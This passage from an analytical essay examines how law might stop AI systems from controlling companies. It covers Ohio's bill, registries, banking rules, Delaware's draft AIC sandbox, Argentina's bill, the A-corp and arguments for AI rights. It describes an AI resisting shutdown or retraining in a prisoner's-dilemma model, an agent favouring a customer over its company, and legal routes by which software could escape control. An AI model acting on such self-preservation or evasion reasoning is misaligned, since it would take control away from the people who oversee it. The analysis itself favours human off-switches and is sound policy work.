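The ban on office would clearly stop an LLC from naming an AI as its manager. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an operating agreement that names no manager and simply gives effect to a program's output. A judge might find that the program has a "similar role", but would then have to explain why a program that sets prices or approves refunds does not. The bill is also vague about the consequences of breaking the ban. If an appointment is void, the LLC's members, if it has any, can presumably take over. A zero-member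 LLC has nobody to do so, and suppliers who have already dealt with the program would have to rely on the ordinary rules about when a company is bound.

The ban on property would change little for a company, a trust or a human proxy, because a legal person already holds the title in each case. It would matter more for a program that holds crypto-assets with only a key. The bill attributes an AI's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", so the $200,000 in the earlier example would have an owner. But three different businesses may develop, deploy and operate the program, and the bill does not rank them.

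The definition of an AI's "owner" leaves a more serious gap. The owner must properly oversee any system that could affect safety, property or human welfare, and can be a corporation or any other recognised entity that controls or deploys the system. An LLC run by an AI could therefore be that AI's owner, and the duty to supervise the AI would fall on a company whose decisions the AI makes.

The bill deals better with thinly funded companies. A claimant could try to hold the people behind an AI-related company liable by showing that somebody intentionally undercapitalised it to avoid paying damages. This approach is closer to California's in *Minton* than to New York's in *Walkovszky*. Intention could be difficult to prove, but the claimant could instead show that a company structure had hidden or deflected liability for harm caused by AI.

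Ohio has not adopted any of this. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, when the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill. As of early December 2026, no later vote was known, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's two-year session ends. A 2026 Missouri bill contains the same two bans, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary. Legislators there had introduced a nearly identical bill the year before.

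### A human with real control

Hoel and Aguirre propose regulating control directly. As Markovic describes the proposal, every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction would need at least one accountable human, a known person who actually controls the company and answers for its conduct. This duty would apply from the day the company opened, whereas California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI after harm has occurred.

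Blycha and colleagues explain that the law deals with AI by tracing its acts to legal persons, which are in turn tied to identifiable humans. A company with no members, or two companies that own each other, can break the tie between the legal person and a human. The duty to have a human in control of every company would restore that tie. It would also cover companies whose members are powerless because the operating agreement is so hard to amend.

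Wyoming's experience shows that "real control" needs a definition. A workable one would require a human to have the legal power to overrule the software, the passwords or keys to do it, and enough job security that someone who sides with the software's decisions could not replace that person for refusing to carry them out. It should also allow several people to hold control together. No single director of a large public company can overrule the rest, so a rule that required one person to have full control would outlaw most listed companies.

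Legislators must also decide what happens to a company that breaks the rule. Immediate dissolution could hurt employees and customers. A milder penalty would stop the company from suing until it names somebody, but still let others sue it. The storage LLC could not then sue for its $40,000, but a customer who had lost files could still sue the LLC.

This duty would not apply to a lone proxy who rents a server room without forming a company. It would apply to an ordinary trust only if legislators extended it to trustees.

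### A register of AI agents

Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry in which each AI agent has an identifier, like a car's number plate, that ties it to a human supervisor. The registry could help injured people find someone to sue. It could also help courts deal with companies that copy themselves. If each entry listed the companies an agent could act for, a judge could see that the same program ran both the old company and its replacement, even if they had different nominees.

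Number plates work partly because a car remains a single car, but an agent can start other agents. If each of the cap seller's 80 agents started ten more, and each of those started another ten, he would have to register 8,880 agents, which might run for only an afternoon. The algorithmic corporation in *How to Count AIs* avoids this problem because one company is responsible for all of its agents. A registry could do something similar by requiring one entry for each account or key that can legally bind a person or company, however many agents use it.

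An agent without an identifier would be harder to spot than a car without a number plate, because a supplier who receives an online order may not know that an agent sent it. The registry would therefore depend on banks, server companies and AI suppliers checking for an identifier before they deal with an agent. As with a verified name on a company register, even an accurate entry would not show whether the supervisor can switch the agent off.

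The same proposal would ban AI reasoning that humans cannot read and increase liability for developers who build opaque agents. That should help prosecutors who need to know why a company acted, although a readable explanation may still be inaccurate. Neither measure would close any of the routes by which an AI could gain control of a company.

### Exclusion from banking

Hoel and Aguirre suggest using FATF standards to cut companies without human control off from banks. This would hurt a business that pays rent or wages more than one that deals only in crypto-assets. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner requires a human, and the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, has asked how to apply it to a company controlled by an AI. One answer would be to make banks refuse any company that cannot identify a human with the power to stop its payments, so that naming a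 senior manager would no longer be enough.

FATF cannot impose this by itself, because its standards do not bind countries and enforcement is uneven (Bello, 2026, *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*). The United States is a poor place to start. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF's 2026 evaluation rated American transparency about company ownership "Low" and put the country under enhanced follow-up. But American regulators could expand the identity checks that banks already make to include a question about stopping payments, without waiting for an international agreement.

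### Memberless companies, circular ownership and thin capital

A legislature could instead close particular gaps in company law. The simplest change would be to stop operating agreements from overriding the uniform act's 90-day limit on memberless LLCs. This would end the dispute between Bayern and Scherer in any state that adopted it. Bayern's family company would still have time for the children to join, but his fund for mathematical proofs would need a member or a different legal form. The rule would not affect an LLC whose only member is another LLC.

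Circular ownership is harder to forbid. A ban on two companies owning each other would miss a ring of three, and a ban on all rings would disrupt business groups that have held stakes in one another for decades. Requiring that a human own some share is not enough either. Suppose company A owns 99% of B, B owns 99% of A, and one woman owns the remaining 1% of each. Let *a* be the share of A that ultimately belongs to her. Both companies have the same ownership structure, so *a* = 0.01 + 0.99*a*, which gives *a* = 1. All the profits are ultimately hers, because nobody else can receive them, yet she has only 1% of the votes in each company.

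Delaware's corporate rule against a subsidiary voting its parent's shares suggests a better approach. If A and B could not vote their stakes in each other, the woman's 1% would carry the only votes, and she would control both companies. For LLCs, the law would also have to let her votes change the operating agreement, since Bayern's design works without any voting. Where no human has even 1%, the state could treat both companies as memberless.

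Minimum capital requirements address companies with too little money for fines to deter them. A flat requirement of $50,000 would make Delaware's 2.3 million businesses set aside $115 billion in total, mostly against harms they will never cause. Compulsory insurance would be cheaper for safe businesses. A company with a 1% chance each year of causing a $2,000,000 loss would pay at least $20,000 a year, while one with a 0.01% chance might pay a little over $200. Insurers would also have a reason to ask who can stop a company's software.

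Many countries restrict insurance against fines or deliberate wrongdoing, so requiring AI-controlled companies to carry insurance would do more to compensate victims than to deter crime. A deposit with the state could cover fines, and legislators could require one only for activities with large potential losses. Either requirement would leave software in control of the company, but would make it more likely that victims are compensated or fines are paid.

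### Paid figureheads and ordinary businesses

Hoel and Aguirre have no solution yet to paid figureheads, who can satisfy almost any rule that requires only a named person. Legislators could make the job less attractive by limiting how many companies one person may answer for, requiring insurance, and voiding any contract term that penalises the person for overruling the software. They could also hold whoever hired the figurehead equally responsible, including a founder who still profits from the company. A well-prepared figurehead could still pass a live control test, but the company would then at least have someone who can stop the software.

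The duty would cost most businesses little, because a human already controls them. If naming that person took 15 minutes a year at $40 an hour, Delaware's companies would spend about $23 million in total, or $10 each. Checking the answers would be the expensive part, so officials should reserve live tests for suspicious companies and a small random sample. The end of federal ownership reporting for American companies suggests that even a cheap form may be politically difficult.

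### Companies formed abroad and anonymous software

A founder can still avoid a strict company statute by forming the company in a more permissive place, and Hoel and Aguirre leave open how far other places could restrict that company. American states already generally require companies formed elsewhere to register before doing local business, and usually stop them from suing in state court until they do. A state could also ask the company to name its accountable human on the registration form. A court is more likely to uphold a rule about who may lend money in California than one about who may manage a Marshall Islands company.

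The remaining case is a foreign company that sells only online and does too little in any one state to have to register there. Banks and payment firms are better placed to question it. A US federal rule would avoid many of the constitutional limits on individual states.

Strict rules might also persuade people to run software without a company, on servers rented from providers that accept crypto-assets and don't check who their customers are. This would be a bad choice for an ordinary business, which would lose its bank account and its ability to enforce contracts, but someone running ransomware would lose less. Not everyone agrees that excluding AI is the cautious choice. Markovic notes that the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI some rights could make humans safer. Legislators can reduce the risk by keeping compliance cheap for companies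 with a human in control. They could also require server companies and AI suppliers to verify their customers' identities, though this would miss a program that runs on its operator's own machines.

The table compares the rules, assuming that each is the only new rule and that officials enforce it. "Open" means that software could still use the route.

| Rule | LLC | DAO | Trust | Human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
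| No personhood for AI | Open, with some doubt if there are no members | Open | Open | Open |
| No AI officers or managers | Closed if the AI is the named manager, doubtful if the agreement adopts its output | Doubtful if code shares management | Open through a human or corporate trustee | Open |
| No AI ownership of property | Open, because the LLC owns it | Open if registered, but AI-held tokens belong to someone else | Open, because the trustee owns it | Open, because the proxy or a principal owns it |
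| Accountable human with real control | Closed unless a human can overrule the software | Same if registered, hard to enforce otherwise | Open unless the duty covers trustees | Open outside a company |
| Registry of AI agents | Open, but easier to trace | Open, but easier to trace | Open, but easier to trace | Open, but easier to trace |
| No bank account without a human who can stop payments | Open with such a human, or without a bank | Open for business in crypto-assets | Open through the trustee's account | Open through the proxy's account |
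| Mandatory dissolution of memberless companies | Closes only the zero-member LLC | Closes only a registered DAO that loses its members | Open | Open |
| No votes for circular holdings | Closes the cross-owned pair if the remaining votes can change the agreement | Closes rings of registered DAOs on the same condition | Open | Open |
| Minimum capital or insurance | Open, but victims are likelier to recover money | Same if registered | Open unless the rule covers trustees | Open unless the activity requires cover |

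## Judging company forms designed for AI managers

Officials in Delaware have drafted a law that would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a kind of company that must have an AI as its manager. Ohio's bill, by contrast, would void such an appointment. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in a draft dated 2 June, businesses could try out the AIC in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test during which the state can waive some of its rules.

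*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the fullest case for the plan. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* essay with Gervais, founded the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that a ban would fail because AI agents can already trade and would move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They also argue that a recognised legal form would give injured people a defined entity to sue and let officials see what the agents do.

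This argument counts more against a ban than for the AIC. An ordinary Delaware LLC can already follow a program's decisions, and the draft would not stop anyone from using an LLC that way. The AIC is therefore an improvement only if it makes software more accountable than an LLC does and businesses still choose it.

### What the agent could and could not do

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions to pursue set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC's only owner, called its member, designates the agent as manager, and the agent then runs the business and can bind the company. If the AIC loses its manager, for example because a supplier withdraws the AI model, the member must run the company and designate another agent within 30 days.

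*Delaware AIC* (Stan 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the member would own the entity. The draft treats the agent as a "person" only in provisions about the manager. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member can enforce it. The agent would be a person on Bayern's thin conception, which requires only one legal relation for personhood, because it would have a power to bind the company and a duty to follow the agreement. It would still not be a person in the ordinary sense, since it could not own anything or go to court.

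Under the draft, only the member may start a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so the AI agent could not decide to sue. Yet Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. If Maxwell's storage service became an AIC and a customer owed it $40,000, the program could send reminders, but the member would have to bring the claim. This requirement would make the mass litigation that Hoel and Aguirre fear harder to automate.

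### An owner that software might also run

The draft's company law would let an individual be the member of an AIC. But the sandbox admits only entities formed in Delaware, and each successful applicant must become the member of its AIC, so during the test every AIC would belong to a corporation, an LLC, a limited partnership or a statutory trust.

An AIC without a member dissolves at once, and its operating agreement cannot change this. This rule blocks Bayern's zero-member route more firmly than the uniform act's 90-day limit does. The draft also bars an AIC from being another AIC's member, so two AICs could not own each other directly.

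On paper, a founder could get around that ban by having one AIC own an ordinary LLC, which would then be the member of a second AIC. The founder could also make the member an LLC that already follows a program, such as one of the two in Bayern's cross-owned pair. The draft has no rule about who controls an LLC that becomes a member. The same program might manage the AIC and make decisions for its owner, so the program would be responsible for supervising and replacing itself. Ohio's bill has a similar weakness.

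The draft requires the AIC's registered agent to have contact details for a member representative, a human who acts for the member. But this person doesn't need passwords or the power to overrule the AI, so a paid nominee could fill the role.

The gap would probably matter little during the test, because the committee that admits applicants can ask who controls an LLC and reject it. It would matter more if Delaware made the AIC permanent, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the test goes well, and dropped the screening. Legislators could close the gap by requiring that at least one identified human be able to dismiss the agent and shut it down, either directly or through other companies.

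### Capital and the liability shield

The draft is much stricter about money than LLC law. The secretary of state will set a minimum amount of cash that an AIC must hold. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible ones such as pending claims, by more than the same amount. It also needs enough capital for its line of business. It may not pay its member a distribution that would leave it short of these requirements, and if it falls short anyway, the member has a duty to put in more, which a creditor can enforce.

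Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $500,000 in assets and $100,000 in debts. A court then orders it to pay $2,000,000 to a business whose records its agent deleted. The AIC now owes $2,100,000 and needs more than $2,200,000 in assets, so the member must pay the AIC more than $1,700,000. If a creditor can collect that sum, the member has hardly any limited liability.

But another clause protects the member from the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", if the only reason for liability is being the member. A judge would have to reconcile this clause with the duty to add capital. She might treat the duty as a specific exception to the protection, or she might hold that the duty covers the normal needs of the business but not a disaster. The wording supports either reading, and her choice could decide whether the victim recovers most of the $2,000,000.

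Commentators disagree about how far an AIC would protect its owner. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether it really would. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection looks too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Each could be right about a different kind of member. A large corporation that joined the sandbox directly might have to pay a judgment in full. An LLC formed just to join could pay only what it had, and its own owners would ordinarily owe nothing. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital when they apply, but the draft does not clearly require them to maintain it.

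The member also loses the shield by using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". This exception is wider than it sounds, because the definition of the phrase includes conduct that the member didn't know, but should have known, was of a prohibited kind. The member loses the shield too if it allows business that it should have known fell outside the AIC's stated purpose.

But if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, a claimant cannot hold the member liable just by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. Courts sometimes hold owners liable on those grounds, so the member of an AIC would be safer in this respect than the owner of an ordinary LLC. Zeberkiewicz describes the liability shield as the reason a business would join the sandbox at all.

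Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The best answer is that LLC law already protects the owners of dangerous businesses, usually with no minimum capital. This answer holds only if the minimum capital for a company form designed for AI managers is high enough. In the earlier example of a fine, the authorities needed to be able to collect at least $2,000,000 to deter the offence, so a minimum of $100,000 would be far too low.

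### Activity logs and presumed knowledge

The agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record, and the operating agreement cannot waive this duty. The business running the test must keep its records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. If checking a price counts as an action, an agent that checked once a second would create about 31.5 million records a year.

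These logs would help an investigator find out what the agent did, but they might be less help in finding out why, because the draft does not require the agent to give reasons. Any reasoning the agent wrote down would probably count as output, though it might not accurately describe how the agent decided.

The draft attributes knowledge more directly than Singapore's highest court did in *Quoine*. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC agreed to sell the café a $90 box of napkins for $9,000, the café would not have to search the agent's records for a note about a typo, because any current AI model can work out that the price is a mistake.

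The clause on knowledge is probably too broad, however, because a capable model can derive a vast number of facts that no business would think to check. An AIC that bought a cheap pump might be presumed to know that the pump infringed an obscure patent, since its agent could have compared the two. A company can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, but it is hard to prove that an AI could not have worked something out. A narrower clause would cover only facts that are in the agent's records or that a careful human manager would have noticed.

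The presumption of intent would be more useful to civil claimants than to prosecutors. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the jury might have thought it had to presume that the defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. A prosecutor who used Delaware's clause to convict an AIC would face the same objection. The clause also does not apply to the member, so it would not help prosecutors convict the people behind the company.

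### Warnings to customers and suppliers

An AIC would be much easier to recognise than an LLC run by software. Its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. Its public certificate of formation must name the member, describe the business and state that an AI agent manages it. A bank officer could find these details on one page, whereas an LLC's are in a private agreement.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must also disclose who is running the test, how to contact them, how to complain, the liability shield and the expected end date. It must state that Delaware does not endorse the test. Anyone who goes ahead after these disclosures agrees to take any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which could be a burden for a small supplier in another state.

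An AIC may test its business only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, this means an AIC could sell storage to a company but not to a student, and Luna's shop in San Francisco could not be an AIC at all. The limit may be deliberate, to protect the public, or it may be a slip, since the required disclosures include where to take a consumer-protection complaint. Legislators should settle the point because it determines whether ordinary shoppers would take part in the experiment. In either case, bystanders would get no warning, including a pedestrian knocked down by an AIC's delivery robot.

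### Who would admit an AIC and who could close it

A committee with ten voting members would admit applicants. The secretary of state would chair it and appoint two members, and the governor would appoint four. The attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would hold the other three seats. An application would need six votes, and the committee would have 30 days to decide unless it extended the deadline.

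Applicants must explain the risks to the public, disclose any criminal convictions of their key staff, and submit plans for running the test and closing it down. They can also ask the committee to waive particular Delaware laws or licences. The agency that enforces a rule can block its waiver, and criminal and consumer-protection laws always apply. According to Spotlight Delaware, two members of the state committee that studied the plan could not predict which waivers applicants would want. When a reporter suggested that an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try. The plant would also need a federal licence, which the committee cannot waive.

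The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent. The draft does not require proof, so the committee should ask for a demonstration before the AIC opens. It could ask for another during the test, as in the live control test described earlier.

Officials could close an AIC much faster than an ordinary LLC. The secretary or a designee can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is breaking the law, exceeding what the committee approved or harming the state's residents. A creditor, the secretary or the attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, acts unlawfully or has had no agent for 30 days.

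This speed comes with few checks on the officials. The secretary of state would promote the programme, run it, set the minimum capital and chair the committee that hears appeals against the secretary's own suspensions. The draft bars review under the state's administrative procedures law. The chief justice would vote on admissions, although appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the chief justice's own court. The chief justice could send a designee to the committee or step aside from a case, but giving the seat to someone else would be simpler.

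The time limits also fit together badly. Each test can last 24 months, the sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the law expires 36 months after enactment. If the sandbox started six months after enactment, the latest start the draft allows, it would close just as the law expired. The committee's final report could be due six months later, when the duty to write it might no longer exist. Claimants can have up to three years to sue a dissolved AIC, so some claims could outlast the law that governs them.

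### Confidential records and the role of Norm Ai

Records that businesses submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn thinks this raises questions about transparency and accountability. Officials could share the records with other regulators, auditors and grand juries. The public would get the certificates and a final report with any confidential information left out.

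That is hard to reconcile with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's promise to "pilot agentic commerce in daylight". Businesses have good reason to protect their code and customer lists, but legislators and voters deciding whether to keep the AIC will want to know how often agents caused harm and how often somebody had to stop them. The committee could publish those numbers without naming anyone, though the draft makes interim reports optional.

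The plan's backers also have interests in it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai, Nay's own company. Norm Ai also hosts their article on its website and introduces it as the announcement of that partnership. The draft contains no conflict-of-interest rule for the committee, although general state ethics law may supply one. Someone independent of both the company and the secretary's office should judge the results, though Norm Ai's involvement does not make the design a bad one.

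Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new company form would bring in more. During the test, each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 1,000 of them would add only $1 million, or about 0.05% of what companies already pay. The money would tempt the state later, when it had to decide whether to make a popular form permanent.

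The sandbox's results will be hard to interpret even if nobody hides them. Businesses that want to avoid scrutiny can keep using LLCs, so the sandbox will mostly attract those willing to post capital and tell every customer what they are. A good record would show that careful businesses can run AICs safely under supervision, but we would learn much less from it about how less careful businesses would behave without supervision.

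According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative, told Spotlight Delaware in June that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, sent Governor Matt Meyer a letter asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer also warned of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives, and that the governor's office was reviewing the letter.

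### Argentina's promoter with unlimited liability

Delaware's draft relies mainly on the company's money to protect outsiders, whereas Argentina's companies bill relies on a person. President Javier Milei has presented human shareholders as optional but, as Stanciuc reported, the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Neither the representative nor the promoter, who ordinarily sets the company up, has to own shares, so a company could have no human owner and still have a human whom a court could summon.

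If the AI caused a $2,000,000 loss, a victim in Delaware could be sure only of the AIC's assets, and might have to litigate the duty to add capital. A victim in Argentina could also pursue the promoter's house and savings, which might be worth far more than the company or almost nothing.

A company with no human shareholders would lack the people with the best financial reason to watch how the AI spends money. A promoter who remained liable after the company began trading would also have a reason to watch, but would need the power to act. An assessor should therefore check whether the promoter can dismiss the AI or close the company, because a promoter who can do neither is only a guarantor, however large the liability.

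### The algorithmic corporation and its incentives

An AIC has one designated agent, but that agent may run as hundreds of copies at once. To address this, *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. An A-corp should tie each act to a human owner and also identify a stable group of AI systems that can respond to the threat of liability.

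According to the article, self-interest would form that group. An AI that needs its A-corp's money has reason to share the company's keys only with systems that will spend the money on the same goals, so copies would end up grouped into companies by their goals. A court could then fine a company without first deciding which of a thousand copies was to blame.

As with fines, this works only on a company with enough to lose. Suppose a $5,000 safety check would cut the chance of a $60,000 judgment from 20% to 10%. For a company that can pay the judgment, the check saves an average of $6,000, which is more than it costs. A company with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the check saves it an average of only $2,000 and isn't worth buying. The A-corp would therefore work better with a minimum like Delaware's.

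The article also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an AI will guard the company's money as its own. A model might follow a persuasive customer's instructions against the company's interests, as Claudius did when it gave away discounts. Better models make such mistakes less often, but if thousands of A-corps use the same model, their managers may have the same goals and might favour one another over their human owners. The boundaries between companies would then be much weaker than the article suggests.

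Even if the incentives fail, the A-corp would connect each act to a human, which is more than Delaware's draft guarantees. Chesterman's warning about synthetic fronts applies to both forms, because a human could take the profits and blame the AI for the harm. The A-corp partly addresses this by making owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But an owner who understands little about the AI may have been unable to prevent much, so courts would need to treat careless ignorance as a failure in itself.

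### Whether AI rights would make people safer

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) goes further, arguing that giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries would reduce the risk of violent conflict with humans. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

The argument starts with an AI whose goals differ from ours. Humans may currently switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, so it has a reason to resist before they do. Humans who expect resistance have a reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer peace to conflict, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The following numbers are only illustrative.

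| | The AI holds back | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

If the AI holds back, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein propose trade as the remedy. Suppose enforceable contracts let each side gain 1 more every year for ten years, as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth 13 to each side, while a surprise attack still brings the attacker only 5, so neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein doubt that protections for AI welfare alone would have this effect, because humans would gain little from honouring them and an AI could not count on them to last.

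In this example, contracts make peace possible but don't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1 instead of 0, so each side must also trust the other. Peace also becomes less attractive as AI grows stronger. If the AI could seize 20 by force, the 13 from trade would not be enough to prevent an attack. Trade also wouldn't help much if humans had little left to sell. An AI with limited time might still pay people for work it could do better itself, to free its time for more valuable work. But an AI that can easily copy itself has less need to save time.

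The argument gives little support to the AIC or the A-corp. An AI will rely on a contract only if humans cannot cancel the benefits whenever they choose. The member of an AIC can dissolve it at any time and take whatever remains after its debts are paid, and the agent cannot sue. In Kurki's terms, this arrangement is closer to the Roman slave's revocable fund than to legal personhood. Delaware could make the agent more secure only by weakening the human power to stop it, which is one of the draft's main safeguards.

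Chesterman objects that nothing forces a state to make this trade now, and that anyone who defends personhood on instrumental grounds must show a benefit that existing law cannot provide. Salib and Goldstein would reply that existing law protects an AI's human users but does nothing for the AI's own goals. That reply is stronger if AI systems come to have stable goals and enough power to threaten people who ignore them. But the case for rights is then strongest when granting them would be most dangerous, because an AI that could threaten humanity could also use its property to become more powerful. If the experiment goes wrong, a company with a human owner and a real off-switch is easier to withdraw than rights granted to an AI.

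### Owners, decisions, debts and off-switches

| Proposal | Who owns | Who decides | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the test | The AI agent, except that only the member can sue for the company | The AIC, then perhaps the member through the duty to add capital | The member, the secretary of state or the Court of Chancery |
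| Argentina's bill | Shareholders, who need not be human on Milei's account | The AI, with a human legal representative | The company and the human promoter, without limit | Depends on the powers of the representative and promoter |
| A-corp | A human | The AI systems that share its keys | The A-corp, and its owner for harm the owner could reasonably have prevented | The owner, if the owner really controls the master key, or a court |
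| Salib and Goldstein's AI rights | The AI owns its own property | The AI | The AI, from its property | Nobody at will, though a court could seize its property |
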